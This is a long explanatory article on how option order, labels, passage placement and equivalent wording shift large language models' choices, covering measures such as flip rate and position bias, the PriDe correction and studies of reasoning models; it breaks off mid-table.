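# How order, layout, emphasis and equivalent wording change the choices of large language models

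## What a neutral cue is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that continues whatever text a user supplies. People increasingly use these models to make choices, such as picking one of four exam answers, judging which of two essays is better, shortlisting job applicants or selecting a product from a shop's page. Researchers study, among other things, whether a model's choice stays the same when only the presentation of the facts changes.

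Suppose a clinic asks a model to choose between two infusion pumps. Pump X costs $2,000 and has a five-year warranty; pump Y costs $1,700 and has a two-year warranty. The clinic sends two versions of the question that differ only in which pump is listed first. If the model consistently picks X from one version and Y from the other, neither price nor warranty can explain the difference. The order of the pumps is a structural cue, which is a feature of an input's presentation (order, label, place, typography, format) that gives no reason to prefer one option. Invariance means that a choice stays the same when only a structural cue changes.

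The idea comes from the study of human decisions. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described invariance as an essential condition for any theory of how people ought to choose, so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. They treated two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as alternative descriptions of one thing. The two pump questions clearly meet this criterion, but other changes of presentation are harder to judge.

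### Three grades of neutrality

The safest grade of neutral cue is pure form, which covers the order of the options, labels such as "A" and "B", and letter case. None of these implies anything about a pump's price or reliability. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of influences on a model's decision. It lists ordering and capitalization among surface changes that add no semantic content, and puts expert endorsements, survey results and other claims of evidence in a separate class.

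Equivalent wording changes the words but not the facts they state. If 600 people are at risk, "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 die" describe the same outcome, and Tversky and Kahneman built their well-known disease problem on that pair. A listener may still learn different things from two logically equivalent versions. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two wordings information-equivalent only when nobody can infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker chose.

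In the standard example, people rate ground beef higher when it is described as "75% lean" than when it is described as "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the traditional account treats this as an error caused by the pleasant associations of "lean". On a rival account, "75% lean" implies that beef is typically less lean than this, "25% fat" implies that it is typically less fatty, and a buyer who uses this information is behaving sensibly. Deciding between the accounts requires studying how speakers choose their wording. Sher and McKenzie note in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that people are more likely to describe a generally impressive research team by its success rate than a generally incompetent team with the same record, so the wording carries information about the team. They leave open whether the wording of risky choices, such as the disease problem,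 conveys information in the same way.

Some cues that look neutral may carry information, such as the date on a document, a rank in search results, or the words "current policy" beside one option. A later date can mean fresher facts. A high rank reflects an earlier judgement of relevance. "Current policy" implies that someone once chose the option, that it has worked well enough to be kept, and that replacing it may have drawbacks. A model that changes its choice in response to such a cue may therefore be reasoning well.

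This is why only pure form and equivalent wording give clean tests of invariance. In both cases the two versions state the same facts, so the facts cannot explain a consistent change of choice. Equivalent wording leaves some doubt, because a model trained on human writing could have learned the regularities that Sher and McKenzie describe. With a date or a search rank, a change of choice shows only that the cue had an effect. To call the change a mistake, the experimenter must also establish that the cue was uninformative in that setting, for instance by assigning dates at random and saying so in the prompt. The setting matters for order too, since being first is uninformative among shuffled exam answers but may be quite informative on a search page.

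### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model processes these as a sequence. Most models use causal attention, which means they process each token using only that token and the ones before it. Swapping two options therefore changes the computation even though the facts are the same. At the end of the sequence, the model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

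When the answer is a single letter, an experimenter can read the model's probabilities for the option letters directly, without having it write a response. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) did this with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and took the most probable option letter as the answer.

Temperature controls how the program picks a token from the probabilities. At temperature 1 it draws in proportion to them, so an option with probability 0.52 comes up in about 52 of 100 runs. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly, and at temperature 0 the program always picks it. If pump X has probability 0.52 when listed first and 0.48 when listed second, moving it from first to second lowers its share of choices by four percentage points at temperature 1 but reverses the choice completely at temperature 0. A reversal at temperature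 0 therefore does not measure how strongly the cue acted.

Temperature 0 does not make hosted models perfectly repeatable either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge pairs of answers. Inconsistency fell at temperature 0 but did not disappear. Yagubyan lists the batching of requests and small numerical differences between runs as possible causes.

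A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of this kind. When comparing studies, it matters whether a model reasons because of its training or because of an instruction. Blandfort and colleagues switched built-in reasoning on and off for models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, but they instructed Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such mode, to think step by step. With either method, the final answer depends on which chain is sampled, so the experimenter has to run the prompt several times rather than just read the probabilities of "A" and "B" before the chain begins.

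### Position bias, label bias, framing gap and flip rate

In the pump example, a model might pick X, over many runs, 80% of the time when X is listed first and 20% of the time when it is listed second. This is position bias, a tendency to choose whatever is at a certain place in the input or, with longer texts, to make better use of it. The bias is called primacy when it favors the first item and recency when it favors the last. Averaged over the two orders, the model picks X 50% of the time. An indifferent model, which effectively tosses a coin, has the same average, so someone who sees only the average can't tell the two models apart.

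*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between a text by a person and a text by a model. In these experiments, a selector that always takes the first text scores exactly 0.5, whatever the texts contain. Across 27 recorded runs with older models, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 0.109 to 0.923. More recent models also differ. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the position bias of models that grade summaries, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position while DeepSeek V4 Flash was close to neutral.

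Counterbalancing means showing every option equally often in every position, so that the effect of position cancels out in the average. With two options, this requires both orders. Blandfort and colleagues, for example, ran each comparison four times in each order. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to test, but a Latin square needs only ten orders to place every option exactly once in every position. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) use one in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. Counterbalancing gives a fair estimate of how often a model picks X overall, but order can still affect the answer a clinic gets when it asks only once. To measure the bias itself, the experimenter has to keep the results for each order separate.

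Label bias is a preference for an option's label, such as "A", whatever the option says. Most experiments reorder the options but leave the letters in place, so "A" is always first and label bias is hard to separate from position bias. Separating them requires changing the labels while keeping the order fixed, or the reverse. Ok and colleagues cite earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, who identified a preference for particular letters as a primary contributor to biased choices and also found position effects that varied with the model and the task.

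The usual measure for equivalent wordings is the framing gap, the difference in percentage points between how often a model chooses an option under each wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme gap of 64.5 points. It tested 82 models on two versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose the same option in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other. The paper treats the versions as logically equivalent, but one emphasized individual risk and the other cooperation, so they may not have conveyed the same information.

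The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the choice changes when only the presentation changes. The choice is the option itself, not its letter, so a model that answers "A" to both pump questions has flipped, because "A" was X the first time and Y the second. Definitions vary between papers. Ok and colleagues count a question as flipped if its answer changes anywhere across a full set of rotations, while Liu and colleagues count the share of pairs of orders that disagree. Liu and colleagues also report worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly under every order tested.

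Two sets of pairs can have similar flip rates but different position biases. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model (a model that returns a probability for each listed option in one pass and writes no text), on pairs from two political science studies. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in the other. Jev favoured the second-listed statement by 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study, but by only 0.003 in the second. When some flips favour the first position and others the last, they largely cancel out in the position bias but all count towards the flip rate.

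### The baseline of repeated runs

An indifferent model that samples its answer picks X half the time and Y half the time. If the clinic sends it the same prompt twice, the two answers will differ half the time, so a flip rate of 50% between the two orders would not show that order had any effect. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires running identical prompts as well and comparing the two rates of disagreement. Below is the calculation for four imaginary models, assuming independent runs.

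| Model | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Average for X | Two runs disagree, same order | Two runs disagree, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans to first place | 80% | 20% | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Always takes first place | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Leans to X | 80% | 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% |

The last column exceeds the one before it by (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the chance of picking X when it stands first and *q* the chance when it stands second. This is because swapped orders disagree at a rate of *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, while identical orders disagree, averaged over the two, at *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². For the 80/20 model, the difference is 0.6², or 36 points. Squaring makes the measure insensitive to weak cues. A cue that moves a model from 55% to 45% shifts its choices by ten points but adds only one point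 of disagreement, so with sampled answers it helps to report the change in choice rates beside the flip rate.

Three papers give real baselines. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models multiple-choice questions, sometimes repeating the same order and sometimes changing it. *JEV versus LLMs* includes 493 exact replays. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions. One version of each decision gave the chance of a good outcome, and the other gave the matching chance of failure.

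| Source | Model | What changed | Disagreement, identical prompt | Disagreement, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ok and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | Order of answers | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Ok and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Order of answers | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Ok and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | Order of answers | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | Jev | Order of a pair | 1.4% | 8.8% and 8.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three models pooled | Gain or loss wording | 7.1% | 34.3% |

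On these questions, order has no detectable effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra beyond ordinary variation between runs, and a small effect on GPT-6 Luna. The changes in Jev's choices and in the advice Zhang and colleagues studied are several times their baselines, so chance variation is not a plausible explanation.

The baseline must also use the same number of runs as the test. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer at least once across all four orderings on 34.2% of questions, but the 16.8% baseline comes from only two calls, and four calls give more opportunities to disagree. A model indifferent between two options would change its answer at least once in four identical calls 87.5% of the time. The table therefore compares two calls with two calls for GPT-6 Luna, and the difference due to order is about four percentage points.

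Repeated runs used to measure ordinary variation must have exactly the same prompt, including the order of the answers. Yagubyan reports that repeated judgements differed from the majority verdict 13.6% of the time on average, but the order of the two answers was random on each repetition. That figure therefore mixes the effect of order with ordinary variation between runs and cannot serve as a baseline for either.

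## Exam answers and retrieved documents in a changed order

Researchers first noticed order effects in prompts that contain worked examples. Such a prompt shows the model a few solved cases, say four film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by an unmarked one. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues changed only the order of the examples, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 ranged from near chance to near the best results of the time. One cause was recency bias, GPT-3's tendency to repeat the label of the last example. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found similar swings in models of different sizes, and an order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

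Many systems search a collection, paste the documents they find into the prompt and ask the model to answer from them. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) moved the one document that held the answer to different positions among the others. Models did best when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and in the worst case it was lower than with no documents at all.

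In the same year, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reordered the options of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they looked for the order that helped a model most and the order that hurt it most. Accuracy differed between the two by about 13 points or more on their benchmarks. They suspected that order matters mainly when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is best. Later experiments with investment choices support this.

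### Separating letters from places

A model may pick "A" too often because of the letter itself or because that option comes first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. For each letter, they measured how often the model was right when that letter was the correct answer. An unbiased model would score about equally well on all four letters, so the spread between the scores measures the bias.

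Zheng and colleagues then changed the labels in two ways. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that a question's options might be labelled C, A, D, B from top to bottom. Over many questions each letter appeared in every position, so a preference for the first position could not explain an excess of "A" answers. In the other test they removed the letters and had the models select the text of an option directly, so any remaining imbalance had to come from position. The imbalance usually shrank markedly but did not vanish, so they attribute it mainly to the letters and only partly to position.

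Removing the option letters does not always help. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. With letters, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A and Gemini models at B or C, and almost every model underused D. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer moved towards first place. In this task the letters seem to have weakened a primacy effect.

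### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe. It treats the probability that a model gives to an answer letter as the product of two parts. The first, the prior, is the model's bias towards that letter regardless of the option's content. The second depends only on that content.

observed probability = prior × content ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Anyone who knows the prior can divide the observed probabilities by it and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the content part.

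To find the prior, PriDe rotates the options so that each one appears once under each letter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log observed = log prior + log content − log *Z*. PriDe then averages this over the rotations for each letter. Because every letter has held every option, the average content term is the same for all letters, and so is the average of log *Z*. Only the prior can still differ between letters, so it is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities the letter received.

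Suppose a model choosing between the two infusion pumps gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 when pump X is option A, and 0.5 each when pump Y is option A. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32 for B, which rescale to a prior of two thirds for A and one third for B. Dividing 0.8 and 0.2 by these priors gives 1.2 and 0.6, which rescale to a content part of two thirds for X. The other order gives the same value for X, so a single preference for the better pump, X, and a single preference for "A" account for both sets of answers.

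With four options, the correction can change the answer. Here the model leans towards A and treats the other letters alike.

| Letter | Observed | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The correction changes the answer from A to B, because the model gave B nearly as much probability as A even though the letter B did not raise its probability.

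Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small share of the questions and apply its average to the rest, which then need only one call each. This takes far fewer calls than averaging every question over all orders of its answers. However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities and assumes that one prior fits all the questions.

An economics experiment offers a way to check that assumption. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, A or B. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. For the models whose internal scores they could read, Buchanan and Foster computed the log-odds of A, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, for both orders of each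 pair. Half the difference between the two values reflects the portfolios, and half their sum reflects the model's lean towards whichever portfolio is listed first and labelled A. This is PriDe's decomposition for two options.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the lean was stable, at 0.59 on one set of portfolio pairs and an average of 0.56 over ten random sets. For Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-8B, it was 0.30 towards A on the first set but averaged 0.99 towards B on the random ones. A correction fitted on the first set would therefore have worsened the bias on the others. Correcting a model like this requires estimating the prior from questions similar to those being corrected.

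Buchanan and Foster also tried to remove the bias toward the first option by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on portfolio choices, with a penalty whenever it favoured one of two identical portfolios. The first option's share was 49.9% after this training, compared with 57.3% after an earlier version without the penalty.

### The correct answer at A, B, C or D

Most of the early experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated them with newer models, which ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The correct answer was at A for every question in the first run, then at B, C and D in the next three. They report using 14,052 questions, but their total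 of 56,168 prompts is four times 14,042, the size of MMLU's test set.

The eight models in the main test ran at temperature 0 with their reasoning modes off. Li and colleagues prompted them in four ways: with the question alone, with five answered examples, with the added words "Let's think step by step", and with five answered examples that included reasoning. The letters always ran from A at the top to D at the bottom, so the results can't separate label bias from position bias. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer.

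| Model | Question alone | Five examples | Step by step | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

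With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Without the examples, its gap was 15.3 points. A model that always answered "A" would have a gap of 100. Examples also widened the gap for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues took the examples from a published set, and they note that the correct letters in worked examples may be unevenly spread. If so, the models may have copied a preference for certain letters from the prompt, much as GPT-3 copied the last label it had seen.

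Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest of the eight models has the most, but size and bias are only weakly related among the other seven. With the question alone, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2.

Written reasoning made a clearer difference. Averaged over the eight models, the gap fell from 8.0 points with the question alone to 3.5 with "Let's think step by step". It fell for six models, stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 had its largest gap in English, 8.1 points, with the examples with reasoning, although those examples reduced the gap to below two points for five of the other models.

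The task was harder in other languages than in English. Li and colleagues ran the step-by-step prompt on translations of MMLU, using 25 questions per subject, or 1,425 per language.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
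| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, nearly six times its gap in English. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than four points in every other language. Neither model size nor how common a language is easily explains these results. Anyone who wants to know how much a model depends on order has to test it with the language and prompt they will use.

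Small gaps in this table are weak evidence of bias. Even if a model has no bias, its best score of the four will exceed its worst by chance. For a model that answers 80% of 1,425 questions correctly, with independent errors in each run, chance alone produces a gap of about two points. The gap from chance should be smaller here because each run uses the same questions, but DeepSeek-V4's gaps in Chinese and Spanish may still be mostly noise. A gap of 20 points is far larger than chance would produce.

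### Twenty documents

Li and colleagues also repeated the test from *Lost in the Middle*. Each prompt contained 20 documents. Only one held the answer, and it came 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. They used 500 questions in each of four languages, leaving out Japanese.

The old pattern remains but is much weaker. Most models did better when the document came at the beginning or the end, but the gap between the best and worst positions averaged 3.1 points in English and 4.6 in Arabic and Spanish. The largest gap was 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish, while the gap for GPT-5.2 never exceeded 2.7. With 500 questions, chance could produce a gap of up to about four points, by the same reasoning as before, so several of these gaps are hard to tell from zero.

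Better models probably explain part of the decline since GPT-3.5, but the test has also become easier. Nelson Liu and colleagues surrounded the right document with others that a search engine had ranked as relevant to the question, whereas Li and colleagues drew the other 19 at random from the same dataset. Random documents about other subjects are easy to ignore in any position. The new result therefore does not show that current models find the right document equally well among 20 similar ones, which is what a retrieval system usually gives them.

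The shape of the curve also differs between the two tasks. Li and colleagues found that models generally did best when the correct answer option came first, with no similar advantage when it came last. Causal attention makes the positions unequal, but it does not by itself determine which position gives the best results.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Li and colleagues call reasoning models "nearly immune" to position bias. They tested two models with reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and plotted the results as curves without reporting the size of the gaps. On multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V4 already varied little by position with reasoning off, so only DeepSeek-V3.2 had much position bias to reduce, and reasoning did reduce it. DeepSeek-V4 scored lower overall with reasoning on, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because it overthought easy questions.

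Reasoning also flattened the curves for documents. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about two thirds of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had missed the most relevant one. Reasoning plausibly helps because a model that writes out what several documents contain can compare them regardless of their position.

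A much broader test of reasoning models uses the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from ten past tests, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. Every model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and the smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, went from 56.7% to 57.5%.

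Results on individual questions changed more. Shuffling changed whether the answer was right on 0.5% of questions for GPT-5 and 6.2% for QwQ-32B, the most variable of the six larger models. For the two small models, the figures were 25% and 30%. Ku attributes the small models' changes to random variation, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

That balance is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a strong preference for "A" could also produce it. The model would gain the questions whose correct answer moved to A and lose those whose correct answer moved away, and the two would cancel out if the correct letters are evenly spread. Two other results compensate for this weakness. Ku counted how often each model chose each letter and found no significant departure from an even spread, whereas a strong preference for "A" would have produced too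 many A answers. The small models' answers also varied a great deal when the prompt stayed the same. Over five runs, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions. Both checks could still have missed a preference that differed from question to question.

The LSAT leaves little room for bias to show in the larger models, because a model that can answer 98% of the questions correctly has few left on which order could change its answer.

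Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning had the opposite effect on portfolio choices. When they told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, all four leaned more strongly towards one side, and Qwen3-8B also switched sides. The first pair of columns in the table converts their estimates into the chance that a model picks the first of two equally good portfolios. The second pair converts them into the number of percentage points of expected return that the model's favoured position is worth.

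| Model | First of two equals, no reasoning | First of two equals, with reasoning | Worth of place, no reasoning | Worth of place, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 24% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The last two columns matter because reasoning made the models more decisive in general, which would also make them react more strongly to position. But the lean grew faster than the models' sensitivity to the portfolios, so decisiveness does not explain all of it. The exact sizes are uncertain because the estimates with reasoning have no standard errors and a model's log-odds after a written argument mostly reflect that argument's conclusion.

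*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that a given model shows more position bias on exam questions where its chain of reasoning is longer. The paper covers thirteen combinations of model and test, including two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the tests were MMLU and two sets of science questions, and twelve of the thirteen combinations showed the relationship, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

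### Task, size or measure

The kind of task explains much of this conflict. Buchanan and Foster sorted portfolio pairs by difficulty and counted how often seven models, answering without reasoning, chose the same position in both orders. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good. Position bias was present throughout, but it decided the choice only when neither option was clearly better. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had suspected the same of exam questions.

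An exam question that a model can solve resembles the easy portfolio pair. Reasoning often lets the model solve a question it can't solve at once, and the order of the options then no longer affects its answer. Reasoning can't do the same for two portfolios of equal value, because there is no right answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar difference among models that judge answers. Reasoning models tended to favour the last option, but this bias affected them much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference.

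Model size is a weaker explanation. All four models whose bias grew with reasoning in the portfolio test have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show what a larger model would have done. Yet the two small models in Ku's test also reason at length, got about 40% of the questions wrong, and still showed no overall preference for a letter. Large models can also show the bias. In Buchanan and Foster's tests without reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always picked the same letter when shown a given pair of identical portfolios. Size probably matters mostly because small models are unsure of the answer more often.

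Li and colleagues' result differs from that of *More Thinking, More Bias* largely because the two papers make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning on and off, across all questions. *More Thinking, More Bias* compares questions with one another while reasoning stays on. Both results can be true. For example, reasoning could cut a model's bias from ten points to three, with the remaining three coming mainly from the questions it reasoned about longest.

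It also does not follow that long reasoning causes the bias. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it has processed the question, and tends to reason for too long when later steps conflict with that guess. Long reasoning may therefore just occur on questions where the model is undecided between answers, which is where order has the most influence anyway. Controlling for accuracy removes only part of this problem, since a model can be undecided and still answer correctly.

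*More Thinking, More Bias* tests cause more directly by cutting a chain of reasoning at some point and having the model resume from there. TokenFeed's *The longer AI thinks the more it cheats* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model switched from the correct answer to one in its preferred position 16% of the time after early cuts and 32% after late ones. However, the researchers grouped the cuts by absolute distance from the start, so only long chains reach the late groups. Some of the increase may therefore come from harder questions rather than the extra reasoning.

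A cleaner test would fix the questions and let the experimenter set the amount of reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) does this for well-known cognitive biases, but not for the order of options. It tested seven models from four companies, including reasoning models and comparable models without reasoning. The reasoning models had limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and the researchers recorded how many tokens they used. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more.

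## The same passage placed before or after the question

The experiments so far reordered options or documents. In a reading test, the whole passage can also go before or after the question and options. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, compared these two arrangements in 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They took the most probable of the four option letters as each model's answer.

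| Test | Passage first | Passage last | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic, civil service exam) | 39.1% | 32.9% | 6.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 94.2% | 86.9% | 7.3 |
| RACE-M (reading, middle school) | 74.3% | 49.6% | 24.8 |
| RACE-H (reading, high school) | 69.5% | 48.8% | 20.7 |
| Average | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 |

All 21 models did worse on average with the passage last. Ok and Lee attribute the larger gaps on the RACE tests to longer passages, but the difficulty of the tests may explain much of the pattern. Models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on LogiQA, and close to the maximum on SciQ in both arrangements, so neither test left much room for a gap. The gap is also larger on RACE-M than on RACE-H, even though RACE-M has shorter passages.

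### What each token can draw on

Suppose the clinic's prompt reads, "Pump Y failed its safety test. Which pump should the clinic buy? A: pump X. B: pump Y. The answer is". In the other arrangement, the sentence about the safety test comes between the options and "The answer is".

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises this list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens' hidden states to the token's own, giving some tokens more weight than others. With causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

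| Part of the prompt | Passage first: can draw on | Passage last: can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Passage | Question, options, passage |
| Question | Passage, question | Question |
| Options | Passage, question, options | Question, options |
| Final token | Everything | Everything |

Within each part, a token can still use only itself and the tokens before it. When the passage comes first, the hidden state of "pump Y" in option B can include information about the failed safety test, which later layers can use. When the passage comes last, that hidden state can represent only that pump Y is one of two candidates in a purchase, and it would be the same if the passage said that pump X had failed. Ok and Lee write this as zero mutual information between the options' hidden states and the passage once the question and options are known.

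In both arrangements, the final token can attend to the whole prompt but can't revise the options' hidden states. When the passage comes after the options, the model has to find the relevant sentence, match it to an option and produce a letter, all in the final token's single pass through the layers. When the passage comes first, the options' hidden states may already contain much of that matching. The final token also has limited capacity. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes how the last token can suffer from over-squashing, in which the model compresses a long input so much that information is lost.

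Causal attention alone does not imply that the passage should come first, because either order prevents some tokens from attending to others. When the passage comes last, its tokens can attend to the question and options, which they can't do when it comes first. The representation of "pump Y" in the passage could then include the fact that pump Y is option B, and the final token could get the match from there. Ok and Lee overlook this route when they describe the final step as the only place where the model can compare evidence with options. Their results suggest that the models make poor use of it, since accuracy with the passage last was nearly the same as with no passage.

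When the models wrote their own answers, however, the passage helped a great deal even when it came after the question, though it helped more when it came before. On SQuAD 2.0, a test with no options, ten of the models scored 61.2 for word overlap with the correct answer when the passage came first, 49.5 when it came last, and 17.3 without it.

### Rival explanations

Models may do better with the passage first because they saw more training text in that order. Ok and Lee tested this by comparing nine models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The accuracy gap between the two orders was 14.7 points before and 14.1 after. Five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points. These results make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but they provide little evidence about the much larger body of text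 on which the models first trained.

When Ok and Lee asked models to repeat the options, the models did so correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. This is evidence against a second possible explanation, that the model fails to retain the options while it processes the passage.

If causal attention causes the gap, the gap should be smaller in models whose tokens can also attend to later ones. Flan-T5, which encodes the whole prompt this way, had an average gap of 2.3 points. Two versions of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that lets tokens within a block attend to each other, had gaps of −0.4 and 1.5 points. Ok and Lee also cite BERT and similar models, which had no gap, but these models scored below 25% in both arrangements, so their accuracy was already too low for the order to reduce it.

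FalconMamba processes text from left to right without attention, and its gap was about 18 points. The cause therefore seems to be left-to-right processing in general, of which causal attention is the common form. Flan-T5 and Dream probably also learned from text in which passages tend to come first, which counts against the training explanation. But they differ from the other models in more than attention, so the comparison isn't decisive.

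### Interventions on attention

Ok and Lee then changed whether the options could draw on the passage in the same models. In passage-first prompts, they blocked attention from the options to the passage. In passage-last prompts, they replaced the options' hidden states in the middle and later layers with those from a passage-first run (activation patching). They also tried repeating the options after the passage, which anyone can do in an ordinary prompt. The table shows their results averaged across the models in each family.

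| Models | Passage first | Passage first, options blocked | Passage last | Passage last, options patched | Passage last, options repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
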